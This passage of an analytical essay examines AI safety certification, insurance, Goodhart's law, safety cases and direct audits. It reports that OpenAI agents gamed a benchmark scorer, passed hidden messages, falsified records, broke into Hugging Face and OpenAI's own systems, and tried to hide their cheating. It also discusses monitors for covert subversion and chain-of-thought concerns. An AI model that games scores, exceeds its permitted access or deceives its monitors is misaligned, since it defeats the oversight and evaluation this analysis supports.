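1 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 to 1, or 80%.

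Among 1,000 agents, the difference looks like this.

| Source of the three signs | Safe agents with all three | Unsafe agents with all three | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent assessments | 256 | 4 | 1.5% |
| One test | 400 | 100 | 20% |

A buyer who treats the signs as independent underestimates the risk by a factor of 13.

Most real cases probably lie in between. If the certifier's interviews catch a fifth of the unsafe agents that passed the test, and the insurer's questions catch a fifth of those that remain, the odds become

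4 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 6.25 to 1, or 86%,

provided that neither rejects any safe agents. The buyer should therefore ask the certifier and the insurer what each examined for itself. ElevenLabs' certificate and insurance policy both relied on the AIUC-1 tests, so a customer should not count them as two independent endorsements.

Separate tests can also miss the same problems. If three teams test only in English, none of them will find bad advice that a model gives in Spanish.

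### A machine-readable licence to operate

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes to connect testing, certification and insurance deliberately. A high-risk AI system would need a digital licence that hospitals, regulators and insurers could check automatically. The licence would cover a particular deployment, written as

S = (M, D, A, H, C, U),

where M is the model, D is its data, A is the set of actions it can take, H is the arrangement for human oversight, C is the means of controlling it or shutting it down, and U is its intended use. This is a better unit than the model alone. An agent that books appointments and one that also discusses blood thinners would be different deployments even if both ran on the same model.

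The process has five steps:

1. The applicant supplies evidence such as red-team findings, records of data sources, security documents and monitoring plans. The system stores a hash of each item, so that later alterations are detectable.
2. Software checks that every required kind of evidence is present.
3. Test suites and the evidence produce scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment (whether the system behaves as intended), externality (effects on third parties), control and auditability.
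4. Software compares each score with a threshold that depends on the country and the field of use. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of the score's confidence interval must also exceed the threshold.
5. If the system passes, it gets a signed certificate with a scope, an expiry date and a link to the evidence. The issuer can suspend or revoke the certificate after an incident or a significant change.

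Insurers would use the five scores to set prices and would refuse to cover systems without a valid certificate. Saparning expects this to be the main means of enforcement and wants insurers to adopt the scheme before legislatures do.

The design would correct some faults of existing proxies. In high-risk uses a system must pass on every score, so a vendor could not use high accuracy to make up for a missing off switch. The externality score covers effects on people outside the contract, and revocation makes it possible to respond to change.

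But the proposal is untested, and its central rule has an obvious mistake. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, yet requires the score to be at or above the threshold. Taken literally, this rule would pass a dangerous agent with a risk score of 90 at a threshold of 70 and fail a nearly harmless one with a score of 10. A higher score was presumably meant to stand for lower risk. Software would apply the rule as written, even though a human reader could correct for the mistake.

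Saparning also doesn't explain how to turn a set of documents into a number. Without such a method, a hospital cannot know what separates a control score of 69 from one of 71, though the difference might determine whether an agent is kept out of service or allowed to talk to patients.

Saparning claims that a mismatched hash would expose a fake audit, but it would expose only one that somebody altered after filing. If an auditor invents the findings and then files them, the hash will match. The flawed colonoscopy model with a valid signature had the same problem.

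The scheme also counts the same evidence several times. The regulator's permission, the insurer's price and the hospital's decision would all rely on one package of evidence. That would save money and let everyone learn of a revocation at once. However, an error in the test suite would affect every decision, and an insurer that could rely on the certificate would have less reason to run its own tests. Saparning would let insurers, regulators and operators each end an authorisation, but this safeguard is useful only if at least one of them keeps looking for new evidence.

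Whoever ran the scheme would also gain considerable power. Saparning predicts that certification would become indispensable and lists "regulatory lock-in" and "economic rents" among the results. Both would appeal to the scheme's owner but make a bad test suite harder to replace.

### When a certificate helps in court

Saparning also proposes that the certificate serve as proof of due diligence, so that a company could show a court it had taken reasonable care. This gives companies a reason to submit to assessment, and it seems fair to those that really were careful. But it can weaken the incentive to prevent harm.

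Suppose a vendor's agent causes $1 million of harm a year, and courts make the vendor pay for all of it. A safeguard costing $300,000 would prevent $400,000 of that harm, so the vendor buys it. If a certificate halves what the vendor pays for harm, the safeguard saves the vendor only $200,000, so the vendor no longer has a financial reason to buy it unless the certificate requires it.

The certificate is also worth most to the vendors that cause the most harm. Without the safeguard, it saves this vendor $500,000 a year, while a careful competitor that causes $100,000 of harm would save $50,000. If the assessment is lenient, careless vendors will be especially keen to apply, and the mark could suffer the same adverse selection as TRUSTe's privacy seal.

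A court can reduce these problems by treating the certificate as one piece of evidence and still examining what the company did. California's new law on private verifiers takes roughly this approach.

### Goodhart's law

The more a proxy benefits its holder, the stronger the incentive to obtain it by any means. Economists call one consequence Goodhart's law. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once people used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalized the idea, saying that a measure stops measuring well once people aim for it.

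Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens, summarised in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). The examples below apply them to the telephone agent.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure differs from the goal, so choosing the highest score partly rewards the difference | The best of 50 agents on a safety test owes some of its lead to luck |
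| Extremal | The measure and the goal part ways at extreme values | Refusing more requests makes an agent safer until it refuses to tell a patient to call an ambulance |
| Causal | Raising the measure does not cause the goal to improve | Careful vendors keep good records, but writing more records does not make a vendor careful |
| Adversarial | Someone games the measure | A vendor trains its agent on the test questions |

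Goodhart's law is a tendency whose strength depends on how the measure differs from the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution, or how often very large discrepancies occur.

If large discrepancies are rare compared with large values of the goal, pushing M higher still improves G. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the benign case. With a heavier tail, further increases in M become useless (the weak law), and with a heavier one still they become harmful (the strong law). In the harmful case,

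E[G | M ≥ q]

falls as q rises. In other words, a stricter pass mark selects systems that are worse on average.

Suppose that 100 sound agents score at least 90 on a test, and five of them score at least 99. Vendors have also trained ten unsafe agents on the test questions, and all ten score at least 99. With a pass mark of 90, 100 of the 110 agents that pass (91%) are sound. With a pass mark of 99, only 5 of the 15 that pass (33%) are sound. A regulator who raised the pass mark from 90 to 99 after an accident would make the certificate much less informative.

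Crash tests are closer to the benign case, because manufacturers had few ways to improve the score without protecting the driver.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes two cases that have raised suspicion about AI developers' benchmark scores. After Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, its former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun said that the results had been "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different tests. OpenAI paid for the creation of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and kept its involvement secret until it announced its o3 model. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

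The Llama 4 case is fairly good evidence of gaming, since LeCun worked at Meta. The FrontierMath case shows that OpenAI had an opportunity to cheat, which is not evidence that it did. Both cases concern capability tests. A developer would have similar reasons to game a safety test that decided whether it could sell its model, but neither case shows how common gaming of safety tests is.

### The audit society

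A company can also satisfy assessors without meaning to deceive them. In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) describes how auditing had spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, technology, teaching and the environment, and attributes this growth to political demands for accountability and control. An auditor who cannot directly observe good teaching or medicine checks procedures and records instead, and the organisation learns to produce them. The records may then be convincing even if teaching or patient care has changed little.

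Strathern (1997) writes in *'Improving ratings'* that audits of British universities examined the education of students less than the institutions' arrangements for educating them. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI, so an audit against it similarly examines the safety of an organisation's AI less than the organisation's arrangements for managing it.

Power argued in The Independent that without strict outside scrutiny, both business and the public sector tend towards fraud and waste. But he objected that Britain had extended a narrow idea of audit too far and let it displace other kinds of accountability, including local and face-to-face ones. At the hospital, that kind of accountability might come from a nurse who listens to calls and can have the agent switched off.

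Critics of the thesis include Josephine Maltby, whose reply is titled *There is no such thing as audit society*. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses criticisms of how the book explained why these effects persist, and offers in response a later model of how audit trails shape organisations. The book is therefore a good source of questions about AI certification, but not proof that certification will become a ritual.

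### The case for letting markets decide

Someone who rejects a score or certificate still has to decide whether to use the AI system, and often the only alternative is to trust the developer's word. A benchmark score costs far less than an audit and lets a buyer compare many models. In the example above, even three signs that rested on one test raised the chance that the agent was safe from 50% to 80%.

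Proxies may also lead to better evidence. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurers, auditors, large buyers and investors need reliable information about AI, and can make contracts or money conditional on it. A developer that shows it has reduced its risks could then win more contracts and raise capital on better terms, which would give its competitors a reason to do the same.

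The video company Zoom, for example, faced criticism over weak encryption when its use soared during the pandemic. It hired outside security firms to examine its software and then introduced end-to-end encryption. Owners of commercial buildings likewise installed new roofs to reduce their insurance premiums. The US military and NASA imposed safety and reliability requirements on their suppliers through purchasing rules.

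Tomei and colleagues want AI companies to disclose standard information that investors and buyers can compare. This would include the scale and results of adversarial testing, and how much computing power each company uses per quarter for training, safety work and running its models. These figures would reveal company decisions that benchmark scores and provenance seals omit. A large customer could also require access for an independent auditor in its contract, and so get direct assurance instead of relying on a proxy.

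Tomei and colleagues don't claim that markets are enough, and their own formula shows why. They write the value of an AI investment, adjusted for risk, as

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X),

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how uncertain it is, and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. E(X) leaves out harm to other people unless someone adds it. Suppose that a project has an expected return of $100 million, σ is $50 million and λ is 0.5. Its value to the investor is $75 million. If it also causes an expected $60 million of harm to strangers who cannot sue, the investor's figure is still $75 million. With that harm included, it would be only $15 million.

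All the case studies come from outside AI, and some fit it poorly. In one, a building's owner pays for a new roof and benefits from it, whereas the people an AI system harms may have no connection to its developer. In another, BP's investors demanded more disclosure after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which cost the company $65 billion. This shows that investors can force a company to reveal its risks, but may not do so until after a disaster.

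Buyers may not get this information just by asking for it. Vendors often left performance results off the AI FactSheet, although government buyers had asked for them. Vendors are more likely to disclose results if buyers reject incomplete answers, which is easier when several vendors compete for the contract.

Standard measures would make it easier to compare companies. Tomei and colleagues blame inconsistent measures for much of the greenwashing in "sustainable" investment, and hope that common ones would prevent safetywashing in AI. But common measures also give every company the same target to game. It might be better to combine them with unannounced checks.

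### How much of the displacement charge has evidence

Critics say proxies displace real attention to safety. They may mean that companies shift their effort towards whatever assessors measure, or that buyers and regulators stop investigating once they have a proxy.

Evidence from outside AI suggests that measurement shifts effort. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* recounts that Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found extensive gaming of the waiting-time targets the British government set for English hospitals. Hospitals brought extra staff into emergency departments while officials were measuring performance, and cancelled operations elsewhere. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances until staff could be sure of seeing them within four hours of admission. The cancelled operations are a clear case of displacement, because hospitals improved the waits that counted towards the target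 by delaying patients whose waits did not.

The claim that buyers stop investigating rests more on argument than on evidence. Yu and colleagues write that strong benchmark results can create a false sense of security, but their review counts what benchmarks contain and does not measure how people use them. They compare safety benchmarks to fairness measures, which in their view satisfied companies, researchers and journalists while narrowing the debate to technical definitions. The comparison is plausible, but it does not show that anyone would have asked better questions without the measures. Some commentators treated Lemonade's discount as proof that Tesla's software was safe, but they might have been just as confident without it.

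There is also a little evidence against the claim. The industry participants Li and colleagues interviewed did not base their own safety decisions on published benchmarks. They used internal evidence instead, which most buyers lack.

To test the claim directly, researchers could give hospital purchasing teams identical files on an AI telephone agent, add a certificate to half of them at random, and count how many teams asked about wrong advice, vulnerable patients and later changes to the model. If fewer of the teams with the certificate asked about these things, the certificate would have displaced scrutiny. The researchers should also plant a serious fault in the files, because a team might ask fewer questions and still find it.

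## How far direct examination has got

A hospital's purchasing team can study only the files a vendor chooses to send, whereas an examiner inside an AI developer can ask for whatever seems to be missing. In 2026 a few outsiders had enough access at OpenAI to do this, on terms the company had set or agreed to.

### What each kind of access can answer

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access, in which an auditor can only query the model, is not enough for a rigorous audit. An attack that fails through the public interface may succeed when the attacker has the model's weights. An auditor also cannot tell from the outputs alone how the model came to behave as it does or what its developer knew, but can learn some of this from other evidence.

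| What the examiner can use | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | How often does the product give dangerous advice in these test calls? | Does the company run a riskier model in-house? |
| The model's weights and internal activity | Could someone retrain the model to do harm? | Has it done harm already? |
| Training data and records | Did training reward the behaviour? | How often will the behaviour occur in use? |
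| Staff interviews | Why did the company approve the release? | Are the answers true? |
| Incident logs | What did the system do, and in what order? | What would it have done with other tools or more time? |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that most outside assessments still relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers who gave assessors more access did so through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely saw. These developers could also substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

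In some cases, OpenAI had already given outside testers more than public access by letting them read models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI also says it asked outsiders to review its method for an expensive test, in which it retrained its open model gpt-oss to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make the model.

Reviewing a company's analysis takes much less work than repeating it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concerns a training mistake at OpenAI in which automated graders saw some models' chain of thought while scoring them. This could teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. A review like this can catch a bad inference, but it is less likely to reveal that the company left out a relevant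 dataset.

### Safety cases

An examiner with thousands of records needs to know what the records are supposed to prove. A safety case sets this out in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long written safety cases.

A safety case for the hospital's telephone agent might look like this:

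- **Claim:** the agent wrongly tells no more than 1 patient in 200,000 to stop taking a blood thinner.
- **Evidence:** nurses' reviews of past calls, and tests of the software that transfers questions about medicines to a nurse.
- **Assumptions:** the vendor has not changed the model, callers speak English, and a nurse is available to take the transferred calls.

If the hospital starts taking calls in Spanish, anyone who reads the safety case can see that one of its assumptions no longer holds. The agent may still be safe, but the case is no longer adequate evidence that it is.

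*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) gives a more technical example. It concerns a system trained through a game in which AI models argue and a judge rewards the better answer. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the game, where no player could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. In such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
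3. While the system is in use and still learning, its error rate will not rise above a limit, ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

The argument also assumes that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. A benchmark score leaves out the last claim, because that claim connects a rate of mistakes to their consequences.

A long argument can be weaker than any of its parts. Suppose that a reader is 95% confident in each of the four claims. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four hold is

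0.95^4 = 81%.

If the reader doesn't know how the claims are related, the chance that the whole argument holds could be as low as 80%. A developer who wanted 99% confidence in the argument would need much stronger support for every step.

Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world. It wants a safety case to give a clear, checkable argument instead, ideally with a limit on the probability of catastrophe, and says a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes such cases only for frontier developers, so the company that builds the hospital's agent on somebody else's model would not have to write one.

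Safety engineers have reservations about how AI researchers use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find significant limitations in existing work on safety cases for frontier AI. One danger is that developers write the argument themselves and want it to succeed, so they may stop looking once they have enough evidence to say the system is safe.

### OpenAI's rule for training runs

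OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. It therefore proposed requiring the documentation immediately and safety cases once it could write them.

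The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

1. The team responsible for a training run writes a case covering the model's alignment training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour.
2. Another staff member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
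3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid.
5. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The dissent report is a sensible way to counter the bias of the people who write the case, and individual vetoes keep a majority from overruling one worried leader. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so an outside auditor who found a serious flaw would have no power to stop the run.

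OpenAI's September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It does not seem to have published a completed safety case, so outsiders cannot judge how closely its cases resemble those used in aviation.

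At the end of November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before building models beyond an agreed level of capability (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first threshold would focus on whether the developer could reliably monitor the model.

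To decide when a model had reached a threshold, they suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word that actually came next, and the text has n words, perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p_i).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and a better model that gives each one 1/2 has a perplexity of 2.

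This makes a proxy the trigger for direct examination. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but that the values come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without triggering the requirement for stronger evidence, unless the other tests detected the change.

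### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the best-documented direct examination so far when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness, without contacting the others. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way, which would make many of the agents' tasks impossible. Some agents looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages. Over several days, about 700 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face.

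Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could use:

- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged;
- about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including their chains of thought;
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers;
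- GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to help them read all this.

They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not question the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the attack.

The visit was supposed to last two days. At first the investigators had about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They noted in their drafts that this left gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit it supplied 1,196 records, including some they already had, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. METR substantially revised its report as a result, which shows how much the first version had depended on OpenAI's selection and how valuable it is to be able to ask for more records.

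METR then checked whether the larger set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. It concluded that agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 can support that conclusion, because if METR had matched every message, the 95% upper limit on the missing share would be about 3%. Gaps within the records were larger, so METR estimated that it had seen a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

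This evidence let METR establish some facts that no benchmark score would have revealed. About 1,200 agents had used the board. Many knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment and joined in anyway. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, not to steal its answers. At least 7% of the records contained small falsifications, which the agents had made while testing ways to hide their cheating.

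The agents had also worked out early on how to produce the answer that counted as success. They didn't submit it because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got it. METR believes OpenAI ran no such check, so agents could have earned perfect scores on tasks they had not solved, and anyone who saw only the scores would have taken this for skill.

### What METR could not establish

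METR's investigators could not read all the records, since many were millions of words or word fragments long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, and it produced more than 1,000 pages of analysis. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. In one case, it missed a large amount of data, and in another it invented differences between two sets of records. Its summaries also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they described, which could make deception look innocent.

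GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of assistant because about 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on it. METR saw no specific case of the model lying about the evidence, but was not confident that it would have detected one. Still, as METR says, nobody could have read so much in six days without AI. The investigators had direct access to the evidence, but most of what they learned came from summaries by a model whose reliability they could only spot-check.

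Other limits came from the scope, which METR and OpenAI had agreed in advance. It consisted of seven questions about events up to 13 July, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement excluded:

- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies worked;
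- how the agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

In guidance described by The Decoder, METR called for independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and alleged that the attack was part of a wider pattern of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation is unproven, but courts can order a company to produce documents, so the case may bring out evidence that OpenAI would not have shown to outsiders it invited.

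### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for months and may see a problem before it causes harm, whereas an investigator who arrives after an incident can only reconstruct it. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

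On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that appointed a lenient auditor, or none, would face no legal penalty under it.

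OpenAI took the first concrete step on 16 November, when it signed agreements with four assessors. ITPro reports that the assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment requires, and may talk to the staff responsible.

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice |
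| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training |

This is far more than query access, and it includes most of the kinds of evidence that Casper and colleagues asked for. It is less clear whether it fulfils Altman's promise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), praises the choice of assessors but argues that access based on each project's needs falls short of an employee's access. An employee can notice a problem that nobody thought to include in the project plan. OpenAI linked the agreements to the accord, which it says requires independent assessments of its safety controls. But each assessor examines only part of the company's work, and none appears to have the job of giving an overall opinion, as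 a financial auditor would.

Apollo's assessment has the most detailed public terms. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and test four claims:

- training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- if a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

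These claims outline a safety case, and the third depends heavily on the fourth. An empty incident log can be read like a clean test. If the monitors have an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, an empty log makes more than about four attempts implausible. If the chance is only 5%, an empty log is compatible with as many as 58. Apollo therefore has to measure how well the monitors work before it can take much reassurance from an empty log.

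Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. These rules are reasonable protections against leaks and mistakes, but they make it harder to publish a concern that only an employee could have raised.

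The first reports had not yet appeared when OpenAI announced the agreements. Anthropic made its pledge first but does not seem to have announced comparable agreements by the start of December.

### Old faults in direct examination

Direct examiners can depend on the company they examine even when it does not pay them. METR took no fee from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR also acknowledges that it needs good relations with developers and worried that a harsh process might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected some of its decisions while drafting and agreeing redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

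The experiment in Gujarat suggests that the rules Brundage and colleagues propose on financial ties and payment would help with fees, but METR's difficulty was access. If a central fund paid for an investigation, the company could still refuse the next one. Only a legal right of access, such as Illinois will give auditors from 2028, removes the threat of refusal.

Findings also go out of date, some faster than others. The fact that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face won't change, but what the attack implies about OpenAI's current safeguards changes whenever the company changes them. After July, OpenAI rebuilt the systems that contain its models during training. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September, less than a month after METR published its report, a configuration fault nevertheless gave a model in training limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing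 its most capable models for 11 days.

To deal with such changes, Brundage and colleagues propose combining occasional deep examinations of things that change slowly, such as management, with automated monitoring of things that change fast. A new release or serious incident would trigger an extra review. This would handle change better than an annual certificate does, though someone would still have to decide which changes are large enough to matter.

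Most people will never read the evidence, and this is the hardest fault to remove. OpenAI published its own report on the Hugging Face attack, informed partly by METR's work, but METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims. A customer who heard that METR had investigated could easily assume that it had also checked the report, and would then be relying on METR's name as if it were a certification mark.

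Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, its reasoning and how much assurance it gives. The public would get a summary, while directors and in some cases regulators would read the full version. Readers learn more from a grade such as AAL-2 than from a pass, but most would still have to trust the grade. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

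For now, no grade can offer much protection against a developer determined to deceive. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that the two levels meant to deal with such a developer, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. METR's investigation faced this limit when OpenAI assured the investigators that nobody had edited the agents' records before handing them over. The investigators saw no sign of editing, but they had no independent copy to check the records against.
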